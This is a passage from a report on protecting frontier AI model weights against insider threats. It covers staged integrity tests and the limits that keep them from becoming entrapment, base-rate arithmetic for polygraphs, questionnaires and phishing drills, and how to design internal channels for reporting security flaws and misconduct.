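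The court's president, Alexandru Tanase, said that the state may test all its officials and that the problem was the method and the choice of institution, according to IPN's *Constitutional Court pronounces on testing of professional integrity of judges*. The Center's deputy director replied that the decision blocked testing almost completely, since testers could no longer film anyone. But Moldova's later Integrity Law still lists testing among the Center's tasks, according to Network for Integrity's *MD Integrity Law* (2017).

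### When a test becomes entrapment

The Venice Commission's most serious objection was to the bribe itself. It held that a tester who offers a judge money under a false identity is an agent provocateur, someone who incites the offense they are supposed to detect. According to CRJM's summary of the brief, European human rights law allows the state to use an undercover agent only if it already has good reason to suspect the person, someone has formally authorized the operation and its purpose, and the agent adds to an existing investigation without instigating the crime.

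Moldova's law defined an integrity test as passive monitoring, and it let testers hand over money or goods only if the official asked for them or accepted them. But an official can accept a bribe only after someone offers it, so the definition left unclear how far a tester could go in offering one.

Courts have judged entrapment either by how the agents behaved or by the defendant's inclinations. In *Ramanauskas v. Lithuania* (2008), an undercover officer had repeatedly pressed a prosecutor to take $3,000, and the European Court of Human Rights held that agents must stay essentially passive. In *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), government agents had written to a Nebraska farmer under invented names for over two years before he ordered illegal material. The US Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the prosecution had not shown that he was inclined to order such material before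 the agents contacted him.

These rules restrain governments, so an employee who fails a private company's test usually cannot rely on them, but the reasoning behind them still applies. Suppose a tester offers an engineer $1,000, then $5,000, then $50,000, and the engineer accepts the third offer. The company has learned that this engineer will betray it for enough money, which may be true of many people, and it has induced a disloyal act that might never have happened otherwise. It doesn't know whether a real recruiter would have made such an offer. A single offer of a realistic amount gives a result the company can compare across employees and leaves the decision with the person.

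### Steps for an AI company

The first step is to get written authorization from someone outside both the team being tested and the team running the test, such as the general counsel or a board member. The document should state the test's purpose, the pool of possible subjects, the scenario, the limits and an end date. The tester should not be free to change these terms, as Moldova's testers were. If the subjects are executives or the security team, the board should authorize the test and an outside firm should run it.

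The test scenario must involve a real duty that the employee knows about. A company cannot fairly fail someone for not reporting a stranger's offer if it never told staff to report such offers. It should publish the rule, train staff on it and tell them that tests occur, then wait a few months before running the first one.

Before the test, the company writes down what counts as a pass, a fail and an unclear result. Otherwise, whoever reads the record afterwards can adjust the standard to suit the person tested. The criteria should describe acts, such as "agrees in writing to supply the document", and avoid terms like "disloyal attitude".

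The plan should also limit inducement by setting the highest sum the tester may offer, the number of messages they may send and the arguments they may use. It should prohibit threats, romance and appeals to debt, illness or family trouble. The tester must not pose as a journalist, a regulator or a reporting hotline, because staff have to be able to trust the real ones.

Safety checks cover what happens if the test goes wrong. No real secret should leave the company, and no live system should depend on the outcome. Someone with the power to stop the test must be reachable throughout. The company should exclude anyone it knows is going through a crisis. Employees may report the staged approach to the police or the FBI, so the person in charge must be ready to explain the test to the authorities quickly.

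A record of the test protects both sides. Written messages work better than calls because they leave a record automatically and avoid California's ban on secretly recording conversations. The plan should state who may read the record and when the company will delete it. Someone outside the company should confirm the deletion, since Moldova's court found no effective check on how testers kept data.

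The tester or a trained manager then debriefs the employee in private, ideally within days. Moldova's Center could wait six months before telling an institution that someone had passed, which is a long time for a person to wonder whether a foreign agent is still interested in them. The debriefer explains what happened and why, asks what the employee noticed and thought, and gives them a chance to correct the record.

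The company should hold a hearing before imposing any consequences. For a missed report, a reminder is enough. For a clear failure, the company can move the person, at full pay, to work that doesn't require access to model weights while it investigates. A random test should not by itself lead to dismissal, but the company can act on any real misconduct the investigation finds.

### A worked scenario: paid consulting

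Suppose the random draw picks an engineer who can work directly with the model weights. The company requires staff to report any request for confidential information within two working days. A paid consulting offer is a realistic scenario for the test, because consulting firms do pay industry specialists several hundred dollars an hour to talk to investors. An ordinary offer is not suspicious, and a busy engineer may get several a month.

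The tester poses as a consultant from an invented firm and offers the engineer $400 for an hour's conversation about trends in AI hardware. If the engineer does not answer, the tester writes once more and then stops. If the engineer shows interest, the tester makes the improper request, writing plainly that the client wants to know how the company stores its weights and who can approve a copy, understands that this is confidential, and will pay $2,000 for a short written description. The two-day period starts when the engineer reads this message.

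As soon as the engineer agrees, the tester stops sending messages and waits for the test period to end, so that the engineer doesn't hand over any secrets. The tester ignores any attempt to bargain, because a higher price would exceed the limit.

| What the engineer does | Result | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| Reports the improper request within two working days, even after agreeing to it | Pass | Thanks and debriefs the engineer |
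| Agrees to supply the information for pay and does not report it in time | Fail | Suspends weight access at full pay, holds a hearing and investigates |
| Refuses the improper request but reports nothing | Unclear | Explains the duty to report, without a mark on the file |
| Never answers, or declines the first offer | Unclear | Debriefs the engineer and records no result |
| Wants to discuss only public information | Unclear | Checks the rules on outside work |
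| Recognizes the test | Unclear | Retires the scene |

The first row is deliberately lenient. An engineer may play along to find out who the stranger is, or may agree in a weak moment and regret it the next morning. Either way, the company gets an early warning, which is what it would most need if the approach were real. Punishing people who briefly agreed would teach them to hide a first mistake.

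The third row, where the employee refuses the offer but doesn't report it, is harder to classify. Moldova's law would not have counted this as a pass, because it required the official to report the offer. A company could take the same view, but a refusal is good evidence of honesty, and the missing report is more likely due to habit or lack of time. Calling the result a failure would confuse not reporting with dishonesty.

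A pass shows only how one engineer responded to a modest offer from one stranger. An intelligence service might spend a year building a friendship before asking for anything, and no company could fairly imitate that.

### What AI companies have disclosed

Frontier AI companies appear to have disclosed nothing about staged tests of their employees' honesty. The Frontier Model Forum brief, which draws on what member firms had published and on talks with their security experts, mentions no such tests. This is weak evidence about what companies do, because the brief is a general summary and a company that runs such tests has good reason to keep the details private.

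*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), proposes what companies should report under new laws in California and New York and under the EU's code of practice for AI models. On insiders, the list includes:

- how the company vets people for high-risk roles
- violations of security rules, whether or not anyone meant harm
- how many people the company flagged as possible risks
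- whether staff learn to recognize manipulation and coercion
- penetration tests that simulate an insider with help from a foreign state

The list does not include staged honesty tests, although its last two items come close. Delaney and colleagues acknowledge that their proposals on insider threats go beyond current industry practice. They also cite Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which puts sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3, the security standard the company then applied. A company that does not yet claim to stop such insiders may well not have started testing for them.

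Delaney and colleagues recommend that companies describe their defenses to regulators in confidence, since publishing the details would help a malicious insider. The same approach would work for integrity tests. A company could tell the public that it runs them and report how many it ran, how many people failed and how many contested the result. Moldova's testers had to give parliament the same figures each year. The company would share the test scenarios only with the regulator.

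### How tests go wrong

A test scenario often leaks after its first use. An engineer who gets a fake consulting offer tells a friend, and within a week the whole team knows the name of the invented firm. Later subjects then pass because they recognize the test. A company can reduce this by preparing several versions, running them close together and retiring each one after a few uses. It should not order people to keep quiet about the test, because staff who are used to such orders may also keep quiet about a real approach. A leak can do more serious harm if employees start to assume that every odd message is a test and ignore a genuine one. The rule should therefore be to report any such message, whether or not it might be a test.

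Humiliation does more lasting damage. In December 2020, the internet company GoDaddy sent its staff a phishing drill that promised a $650 holiday bonus. About 500 people fell for it and learned that they would get extra security training instead of the money. The company apologized after the story reached the press. The message was realistic, but it exploited a hope that the employer had raised, in a year when many families were short of money. Publishing the names of people who fail, or joking about them in a meeting, has a similar effect. Employees who feel humiliated by the security team are unlikely to tell it when they suspect a colleague.

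Many tests also measure attention when the company thinks they measure honesty. An honest engineer may miss a detail in an email because she is tired, or walk past a stranger with no badge because her deadline is an hour away. Making the fake harder to spot will cause more honest people to fail. A test of honesty should instead make it unmistakable what the other person wants, which is why the tester in the consulting scene states that the information is confidential. If the debriefing shows that the engineer never understood the request, the result is inconclusive, whatever the messages seem to show.

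## Interpreting test results: errors, prediction and deterrence

Even a careful test will sometimes flag an honest person (a false positive) and sometimes pass a disloyal one. The chance that a flagged person is disloyal depends on how often the test errs and on the base rate, the share of the tested group that is disloyal. The base rate at an AI company is probably very low, in which case most flags will be wrong even if the test is fairly good.

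### Why most flagged employees are honest

Suppose a company with 2,000 employees, 2 of them disloyal, uses a test that catches 80 percent of disloyal employees and wrongly flags 10 percent of honest ones. On average, the test flags 1.6 of the disloyal employees and 199.8 of the 1,998 honest ones, so only about 0.8 percent of those flagged (1.6/201.4) are disloyal.

The same calculation is easier to extend when written as odds. Before the test, the odds that a given employee is disloyal are 2 to 1,998, or 1 to 999. The test flags 80 percent of disloyal people and 10 percent of honest ones, so a flag multiplies the odds by eight, to 8 to 999. A pass lowers the probability of disloyalty from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 4,500, but the company already had good reason to trust that person.

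If the company gives everyone it has flagged a second test with the same error rates, and the two tests' errors are independent, the odds that someone who fails both is disloyal rise to 64 to 999. About 21 people fail both tests, and 6 percent of them are disloyal. A third independent test would raise the share to 34 percent. However, more disloyal people go undetected with each added test, because only 64 percent of them fail both of the first two tests and 51 percent fail all three.

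Real tests are rarely independent. Someone who gets nervous when a stranger asks about theft will be nervous at both interviews, and a trained agent may pass both. If half of the honest people and 90 percent of the disloyal people who fail the first test also fail the second, only 1.4 percent of those who fail both are disloyal. A company therefore learns more from a second test whose errors have different causes. For example, it could follow an interview with a check of access logs, since anxiety may make an engineer do badly in any interview but doesn't cause unexplained downloads.

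A higher base rate of disloyalty also raises the share of flagged employees who are disloyal. In Nevo's example, a chief executive is 98 percent sure of the loyalty of each of fifty employees. One in fifty would then be disloyal, and 14 percent of those flagged by a single test would be disloyal. But if the company tests only the 20 people whom RAND would allow to copy the weights, and all 20 are honest, there is still an 88 percent chance that the test flags at least one of them.

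### The polygraph example

*The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (US National Research Council, 2003) works through a similar hypothetical case for federal employees, with 10 spies among 10,000 people and two possible thresholds for failing the test. The table shows its figures beside those for the company of 2,000.

| Case | Disloyal people flagged | Honest people flagged | Disloyal share of those flagged |
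|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 staff, one test | 1.6 of 2 | 200 | 0.8% |
| 2,000 staff, two independent tests | 1.3 of 2 | 20 | 6% |
| 10,000 staff, sensitive polygraph | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 0.5% |
| 10,000 staff, strict polygraph | 2 of 10 | 39 | 4.9% |

The strict setting classifies more than 99.5 percent of people correctly but misses eight of the ten spies. A test that passed everyone would be right 99.9 percent of the time, so a vendor's claim of overall accuracy is almost no help in judging whether a test finds spies.

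Both polygraph rows assume an accuracy index of 0.90. The index is the chance that the test rates a randomly chosen liar as more suspicious than a randomly chosen truthful person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The National Research Council found a median of 0.86 in 52 sets of laboratory data and thought real accuracy was lower. All 57 studies behind its estimates concerned a specific incident, usually a mock crime, where the examiner and the person tested both know exactly what the question means. A screening question, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information, is much vaguer. Only one field study bore directly on accuracy in screening job applicants, and it was flawed.

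The committee also worried about people who train to beat the machine, since the spies who matter most have the strongest reason to learn how. Fairness is also a concern, because some evidence suggests that truthful people who belong to stigmatized groups, or whom others already believe guilty, show the same bodily reactions as liars. An engineer who has relatives in China and thinks the examiner suspects her may well fail for that reason.

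The National Research Council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees. It noted that doctors also use imperfect screening tests, but they usually have a better test to follow up a positive result, and no such test exists for the polygraph. The Council saw good theoretical reasons to combine several kinds of screening but found no serious research on doing so, so the 6 percent in the table is a best case that nobody had tested.

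Congress told the Energy Department to revise its polygraph program in light of these findings. *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) still listed options ranging from expanding the program to ending polygraph screening altogether. Such programs survive partly because they have purposes besides accurate detection. The committee itself thought that polygraphs probably deter some violations and prompt some confessions because people believe they work. It warned that officials may also believe this and relax other precautions.

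### The dispute over honesty questionnaires

Honesty questionnaires have a much larger research literature, mostly because shops have given them to so many job applicants. Researchers measure a questionnaire's validity as the correlation between people's scores and their behavior, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the differences in people's behavior that the scores account for. That share is 16 percent for a correlation of 0.4 and less than 2 percent for a correlation of 0.13.

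Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt combined 665 correlations covering 576,464 data points in *Meta-Analysis of Integrity Tests* (1992), and published the results as *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993). They put most weight on studies that tested applicants and later checked how they behaved on the job. In 23 such studies, with 6,674 applicants, test scores had a correlation of 0.41 with supervisors' ratings of job performance. The correlation with misconduct in general, including absence, rule-breaking and drug use, was 0.39 for questionnaires that ask directly about dishonesty and 0.29 for those that infer it from personality. All three correlations include statistical corrections, such as for unreliable ratings.

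Theft was much harder to predict. When the researchers used detected theft instead of confessions, the correlation fell to 0.13. Employers miss many thefts, which lowers the correlation, but even a pessimistic assumption about the records raised it only to 0.20.

Critics objected mainly to where the data came from. Only 247 of the 665 correlations came from published studies or reviews, and the companies that sell the questionnaires supplied much of the rest. Ones and colleagues compared published and unpublished results and found almost no difference. This somewhat eases the concern about selective publication, but it doesn't settle whether sellers get better results than independent researchers, because sellers publish too.

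Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues (2012), in *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests*, made that comparison. They kept only studies that met professional standards, which left 104 studies with 134 separate samples, written in similar proportions by test publishers and by others. The corrected correlation with job performance was 0.15 overall, 0.27 in the publishers' studies and 0.12 in the others. For misconduct the overall correlation was 0.32, but it also varied with how misconduct was measured. It was 0.42 when people reported their own misconduct, 0.15 when researchers used employee records and 0.11 when other people reported it.

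The replies appeared in the same issue of the journal. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt (2012), in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well*, objected that the new analysis used only part of the evidence and included some scales that were not integrity tests. They added that a gap between publishers' results and those of others does not prove bias, since the two groups' studies may differ in other ways. Harris, Jones and colleagues (2012), in *Test Publishers' Perspective on "An Updated Meta-Analysis"*, argued that the analysis left out studies of whole workplaces over time, and that employers normally use the questionnaires with other measures.

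Van Iddekinge's team answered in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012). Only about 30 percent of the older studies they could obtain met their standards. Some of the excluded studies compared questionnaires with polygraph results and found correlations as high as 0.80, but such correlations are weak evidence about behavior at work. Sackett and Schmitt (2012), in *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, looked for the cause of the disagreement but couldn't find it. They thought neither the exclusions nor the statistical corrections were likely to explain it, and neither side had documented its data fully enough for anyone to check further.

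The dispute matters less for an AI company than its intensity suggests, because the two estimates closest to a security team's concern are both low, though they measure different things. The older estimate, for detected theft, is 0.13, and the newer one, for recorded misconduct, is 0.15.

Suppose, generously, that a questionnaire predicts disloyalty as well as it predicts theft, and that scores and the underlying tendency both follow a bell curve. If the company of 2,000 flags the worst-scoring tenth of its staff, it catches about 20 percent of the disloyal people, compared with 10 percent by random selection. With the much higher correlation of 0.39, it would catch about half, but 99.5 percent of those flagged would still be honest.

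In response to this kind of arithmetic, Ones and colleagues argued that an employer with more applicants than jobs has to reject somebody, so even a weak questionnaire leads to fewer mistakes than choosing without one. That is a good argument for using a questionnaire in hiring, but it doesn't apply to existing staff. The company had no plan to remove any of them, so every false positive is a harm created by the test.

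### Why petty theft says little about espionage

Most of the correlations came from service industries, especially retail, where theft and absence are common enough to study. No company has had enough spies to validate a questionnaire against espionage, so anyone who uses one to screen for spies has to assume that the same trait underlies espionage as underlies theft and absence.

That assumption is doubtful. Ones and colleagues suspected that the questionnaires measure general conscientiousness (carefulness, dependability and respect for rules). A cashier who lacks these qualities may well steal or fail to turn up, but a spy needs to be at least careful and dependable to last. Ana Montes became the US Defense Intelligence Agency's senior analyst on Cuba while spying for Cuba, and a question about employee theft would not have revealed her political motive. Most known insiders also turned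 only after they had joined, when an applicant's score may be years old.

Some evidence, however, suggests that clever staff don't necessarily defeat a questionnaire about ordinary misconduct. Ones and colleagues expected questionnaires to work less well in complex jobs, where people might fake their answers more skillfully, but found the opposite. In 21 studies of such jobs, the correlation with misconduct was 0.68. The sample was small, at 2,246 people, and the researchers called their explanation speculative. The result also doesn't show whether the answers are related to selling secrets.

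### What phishing drills measure

Phishing drills are the one kind of staged test that researchers have studied in large randomized experiments. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large medical center, through eight monthly drills in 2023. The center randomly divided staff into five groups. Employees in four groups who clicked on a fake link saw one of four kinds of training page, while those in the control group saw only an error message.

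Training helped very little. On average the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, and their odds of clicking were 9.5 percent lower. Staff who had recently taken the compulsory annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Over half of the visits to the training pages ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24 percent of the sessions. Those who finished an interactive exercise later had 19 percent lower odds of clicking, though they may have been more careful to begin with.

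The wording of the message mattered far more than the training. A fake notice about an Outlook password caught 1.8 percent of recipients, while one about vacation policy caught 30.8 percent. A security team can therefore largely determine the failure rate by its choice of message. Without a control group, nobody can tell whether a fall from one drill to the next means that employees improved or only that the later message was less tempting.

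A single click is also weak evidence of a person's susceptibility. By the end, 56 percent of staff had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven messages and clicked on the eighth. The average click rate was about 13 percent. If everyone had been equally likely to click, roughly 65 percent would have clicked at least once and about 1 percent at least four times. In fact, 3.5 percent clicked at least four times, so some people are more susceptible than others, but identifying them takes many drills.

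Earlier experiments also found little or no benefit from training. Ho and colleagues describe a 15-month study by Lain and colleagues of 14,000 corporate employees, in which people who received training clicked more often than those who received none. A later, smaller study by the same group found a slight benefit from training, but emails that only warned of consequences for failing future drills worked as well. An experiment by Caputo and colleagues found no significant effect. The most likely explanation is that drills remind people that phishing exists, and the lessons add little.

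AI engineers may know more about phishing than hospital staff, but these results are still a reason not to treat a click as a sign of bad character, or a low click rate as proof that a company is secure. The San Diego experiment also recorded only clicks. Whether somebody reports the message within minutes may matter more to a security team, because one early report can protect everyone else who received it.

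### Whether staged tests deter

Deterrence would be a reason to run tests even if they caught nobody. Police forces share RAND's view that testing deters misconduct. A Parliament of Australia inquiry described the aim as "omnipresence", a general sense that wrongdoing will probably be discovered. DCAF's *Police Integrity Testing* (2021), a brief from a Geneva center on the governance of security forces, says the tests are useful for both preventing and detecting misconduct.

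The evidence that integrity tests detect misconduct is reasonable, at least for targeted tests. *The efficacy of undercover integrity testing in preventing corruption*, by the anti-corruption center U4, reports a 1996 review of New York's police by the consulting firm KPMG. Of 45 targeted tests, 12 ended in criminal failures. None of the 355 random tests, which involved 762 officers, ended in a criminal failure, and only seven officers or groups broke procedure. The difference again partly reflects the base rate, because the targeted officers were already under suspicion. The targeted tests were also more elaborate, so officers were less likely to see through them. KPMG concluded that the benefits of random testing did not justify the cost.

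Police officers in New South Wales failed 37 percent of 90 targeted integrity tests between 1996 and 1999 and passed 27 percent. Most of the other tests were inconclusive or abandoned. In *Police Integrity Testing in Australia*, Prenzler judged that the success of such programs may make them essential against corruption. He found that no Australian force had introduced random tests, except for drugs and alcohol.

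Deterrence is much harder to establish. Nobody appears to have assigned some units to testing and others to none, so claims of deterrence rest on comparisons over time. U4 reports that in Romania, 28 percent of 136 tested employees failed between 2007 and 2010, and 16 percent of 239 failed between 2011 and 2013. The drop is too large to be chance. But Romania used both random and targeted tests, and a shift toward random ones would lower the failure rate without any change in behavior. Staff may also have learned to recognize the tests.

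New York's record has a similar weakness. After ten years of testing, only a few officers a year failed random tests, which one researcher took as a sign of prevention. But the sample KPMG reviewed from the program's early years already contained no criminal failures, so the number of failures had little room to fall.

Public officials in Moldova reported 18 bribe offers and similar approaches in the seven and a half months before testing began in August 2014, and 158 in the four and a half months after. That is a rise from about 2 a month to 35. Customs officers made 59 of the year's 176 reports, and this figure is most of the evidence U4 could find on testing in customs. The figures measure only reporting, and some of the reported offers may have come from the testers themselves. The Anticorruption Center also held 472 training sessions on how to respond to bribe offers, which alone may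 have prompted more reports. This may still be the most useful result in the literature for an AI company, because its security team wants to know when outsiders approach staff.

Testing can also move misconduct elsewhere. Some Hungarian traffic police began to demand bribes from foreign drivers, whom they thought less likely to be undercover officers. An employee at an AI company might likewise turn down improper offers from strangers and accept them only from an old friend.

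Tests deter misconduct only if people can't tell them from real situations. New York City's Commission to Combat Police Corruption, in its *Fifth Annual Report of the Commission* (2001), found that the scenarios in random tests had become so routine that officers might recognize them. The police department replied that even an obvious test discourages misconduct. The commission's view is more convincing, because an officer who can recognize the tests also knows when he isn't being tested.

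### How much testing creates uncertainty

If a company tests a random 5 percent of its staff each quarter, drawing a new sample each time, each person has about an 18.5 percent chance (1 − 0.95^4) of being tested at least once in a year and a 46 percent chance over three years.

For someone tempted by a bribe, the chance that this particular offer is fake matters more. At a company of 2,000 people, the same schedule produces 400 tests a year. If all of them are fake offers and real recruiters approach four employees that year, about 99 percent of improper offers come from the company. Even a dishonest employee should then refuse. This assumes that the fakes are convincing, which is hard to sustain over 400 tests a year. Fake offers also do not deter an employee who decides alone to copy the weights.

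Running more tests also produces more errors. If 10 percent of honest people failed through haste or misunderstanding, the company would wrongly suspect about 40 employees a year, compared with 4 if 1 percent failed. A company that wants deterrence should therefore concentrate on a few realistic, unambiguous tests.

### What a result can justify

A weak signal can justify a step that takes little effort and is easy to reverse. In the company of 2,000, a security team could review the recent access logs of all 200 flagged employees and ask each of them a few questions. It could also check whether they still need all their access, which is worth doing anyway. Suspending all 200 would interrupt a lot of work and insult at least 198 honest people. A short suspension of access to model weights, at full pay, is easier to defend for the 21 who fail two independent tests, though about 20 of them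 are also honest.

Dismissal needs evidence beyond a failed test. If the company fired everyone who failed the single test, it would lose about 125 honest employees for each disloyal one. If it fired only those who failed two independent tests, it would still lose about 16. The National Research Council similarly advised federal agencies that, if they used the polygraph at all, they should treat a failed test only as a trigger for detailed investigation and never as the basis for action against the employee.

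A clear failure in a staged test is stronger evidence than a bad score, because the record shows something the employee did. Someone who agrees in writing to sell a description of the company's defenses has broken a rule, whatever the base rate of spies. But breaking that rule does not make the person a spy, and the company can only guess how they would respond to a real recruiter.

If checks on a flagged employee find nothing, the company should delete the flag. When a yearly test wrongly flags 10 percent of honest employees, an honest employee has a 41 percent chance of at least one flag within five years, assuming the errors are independent. Keeping every flag would soon put a large part of the staff under suspicion.

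A pass warrants equal caution and is no reason to exempt anyone from the two-person rule. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while selling secrets to Moscow, and Montes passed one.

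## Building a reporting channel inside the company

Integrity tests rarely identify a disloyal employee and reveal few technical flaws, so a company depends on its staff to notice and report both. An internal channel is any company-run route for these reports, from a talk with a manager to an anonymous hotline. Opening a channel is fairly easy, but making sure that somebody acts on the reports is harder, as an account of events at OpenAI illustrates.

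### Two flaws that stayed open

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), the Gladstone AI report that called for more intrusive vetting, describes an interview with a former OpenAI researcher who said he knew of several critical security flaws. One could give people access to the weights of the company's most valuable model, though the published report redacts most of the details. Another, in his judgment, would have let any employee copy weights from the company's servers undetected. Red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had discovered this flaw, and it was on record in internal documents and Slack channels. The researcher said people had reported both flaws to security teams and management, but they stayed unfixed for months. He doesn't know whether OpenAI has fixed them since.

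The account comes from one anonymous person and gives only his side. Outsiders cannot judge how bad the access flaw was because details are missing. Alarming stories also help Gladstone's case for a government-backed project to secure AI. Several other researchers told Harris and Harris that security at frontier companies had improved somewhat over the previous year. The account is therefore more useful as an example of how a channel can fail than as evidence about OpenAI's security today.

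If the account is accurate, intake worked, because the right people heard about the flaws, and the failure came afterwards. Perhaps nobody had a deadline for fixing the flaws, or perhaps a manager decided for a good reason that the repair could wait, but nobody told the researcher, who left believing that the company had ignored the problem.

Each flaw may have looked tolerable alone, since access to the weights is less dangerous when the company would notice someone copying them, but together they made it possible to steal the weights unnoticed. A security team should therefore check which open flaws each new one makes more dangerous. A dishonest colleague could also learn how to steal the weights by reading about an unrepaired flaw in a widely read Slack channel, so only the people repairing the flaw should be able to read its description until they finish.

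### Flaws, colleagues and managers

A report about a technical flaw should go to the security team, which brings in the engineers who run the affected system. Usually nobody is accused of wrongdoing, and the person who found the flaw can help fix it. The security team should decide how serious the flaw is, because the engineers have a reason to call it minor when fixing it delays their own work.

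A report about a suspicious colleague needs a few trained investigators and much more secrecy. In a Defense Department study that RAND cites, somebody had noticed worrying behavior in almost 40 percent of convicted cases. In the rest, as far as the study shows, colleagues had nothing to report. If half of the people who notice something report it, and investigators act correctly on half of those reports, the channel stops about 10 percent of thefts (0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5). Raising both rates to 80 percent would stop about 26 percent.

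Most colleagues who look suspicious are honest, as are most people who fail an integrity test, because few employees are real insider threats. The intake form should ask what the person did and when, and leave out questions about character or background. Investigators can then check access logs for an innocent explanation before they speak to anyone. They should also be ready to close the case without openly treating the colleague as a suspect.

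Misconduct by management is the hardest case to handle. An executive might give an outsider access to the weights, for example, or order staff to stop asking about a flaw. Human resources and the legal department normally answer to the chief executive, so neither can investigate the chief executive independently. Reports about management should go straight to a board committee, which can hire outside lawyers.

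A report can also move from one group to another. For example, a flaw becomes a management matter once a manager forbids fixing it, and whoever reported it should then be able to ask for a new handler.

OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026), the best published policy, separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns". OpenAI investigates misconduct, which includes bypassing access controls and taking internal information, and reviews AI safety concerns, such as weak monitoring or a model that behaves unsafely. A server flaw that did not result from someone breaking a rule fits neither category well. OpenAI invites people to report anything they are unsure about, but a company that wants to hear about security flaws should give them their own category.

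### From intake to records

**Intake** works best with several routes, because people differ in whom they trust. OpenAI's staff can report misconduct to a manager, Compliance, human resources, Legal or the company's security investigators. They can also use the Integrity Line, which takes spoken or written anonymous reports. The line has run around the clock since April 2024, according to the announcement OpenAI (2026) published with the policy.

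Contractors have a less direct route. If a matter is not an emergency and involves no OpenAI employees, OpenAI asks them to report it first to their own employer, and expects the employer to pass it on as appropriate. The reported access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor shows the weakness of this rule. A contractor who sees a coworker lending out a login would have to tell their employer first, and the employer may not want its client to find out.

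The policy's main text also does not mention former employees, although an appendix extends protection to them in the European Union. People who have just left often know about unfixed flaws and may feel freer to talk about them, so the channel should accept their reports too.

An **acknowledgment** confirms that the reporter's message arrived. OpenAI aims to send one within two business days. An acknowledgment is more useful if it also includes a case number, the role of the person handling the report and the date of the next update.

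**Triage** sorts reports by the harm they describe. The harm from a flaw depends mainly on what an attacker could take, how many people could exploit it, and whether the company would notice. The deadlines below are suggestions, since no standard sets them for AI companies.

| Severity | Example | Repair or temporary block | When the board hears of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Any employee could copy the weights unseen | Block within a day, repair within a week | At once |
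| Serious | A research server holds an untracked copy of the weights | Within 30 days | If the deadline passes |
| Ordinary | A team keeps old accounts active | Within 90 days | In quarterly totals |

**Assignment** means choosing someone to handle the report who has no stake in the outcome. OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report. After investigating, however, the investigator takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome, and the policy does not specify who fills that role when the report is about senior managers. At Anthropic, reports about breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, went to the executive responsible for that policy, and reports about that executive went to the company's president, according to *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) by the AI Whistleblower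 Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit project that supports AI company insiders who raise concerns. A board member would be a better choice than the president, who is a poor judge of a close colleague.

For each reported flaw, a named person should decide in writing whether to repair it. Leaving a flaw open is sometimes reasonable, for example when the company will switch off the affected system next month. The decision should then give the reasons and an expiry date, after which somebody has to renew it.

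OpenAI's handling of safety concerns falls short of this. Its Compliance team and technical experts check whether the right people are deciding, or have decided, with enough information. If so, they may conclude that the matter is a business or policy decision and take it no further. There is a case for this approach, because many safety disputes are honest disagreements and a compliance officer shouldn't overrule researchers on a technical judgment. But if a report concerns a security flaw, this approach could close it because the right person made the decision, even if the decision was bad.

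Feedback keeps people willing to report. OpenAI promises an update within 30 days, barring extenuating circumstances, and California law requires monthly updates on some anonymous reports. Someone who reported a flaw should also get a chance to test the fix, because they may know how to get around it. Someone who reported a colleague can be told much less, perhaps only that the investigation has finished, because the colleague has a right to privacy.

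**Escalation** should happen automatically when a deadline passes. At OpenAI, Compliance may pass a safety concern to senior leadership or to the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate", but the policy gives the person who raised the concern no right to escalate it. An automatic rule would be safer because a manager who is hiding a problem won't choose to tell the board. If the Gladstone account is accurate, a rule like the one in the table would have brought the copying flaw to the attention of OpenAI's board on the day somebody logged it.

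**Records** should show when each person received the report, what they decided and why, so that an outsider can reconstruct what happened. The company should store the reporter's name separately from the case notes and keep it out of the personnel file. It should also set a date for deleting the name and the notes, typically after five to seven years.

### What companies have published

OpenAI was the first frontier company to publish its policy for raising concerns, in October 2024, after an outcry over the agreements it had used to stop former staff from criticizing it. The current version, from January 2026, grew from three pages to 13. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called it the most comprehensive in the industry. AIWI counted 8 of its 13 recommendations to the company as fully or partly met, although OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when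 AIWI sent them. The remaining gaps include appeals, the independence of the Compliance team and measurement of whether the channel works.

Anthropic followed in December 2025 with a narrower policy that covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy. A security flaw probably counts if it means the company is failing to meet a standard it promised, but a lesser flaw may not. Anthropic handles other violations under a broader policy that it keeps internal. In early 2026 it added reporting routes and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a breach. Allowing informal questions is a good idea because people often hesitate to report something when they aren't sure it breaks a rule.

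Since July 2025, AIWI has campaigned for all the main AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. It asks for two levels of openness. Level 1 is the full policy, and Level 2 is evidence of how the channel performs, such as the number of reports, their outcomes and what happened to the people who made them. More than 35 organizations and individuals have signed the call. AIWI's *Call on AI Companies* (2025), the post that launched the campaign, argues that these policies contain no trade secrets and reports that every insider AIWI had spoken to supported publication.

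The argument about trade secrets is convincing for Level 1. Level 2 needs more care at a small company, where even a count of three reports about one department could expose someone. Still, companies in other industries publish statistics on their cases. AIWI's *AI Companies*, the campaign's main page, cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54 percent did so.

It is hard to tell how much the campaign has achieved. Anthropic published its policy five months after the campaign began, but also shortly before a California law requiring an internal channel took effect. By June 2026, two of the six companies AIWI follows had published a policy, and none had reached Level 2.

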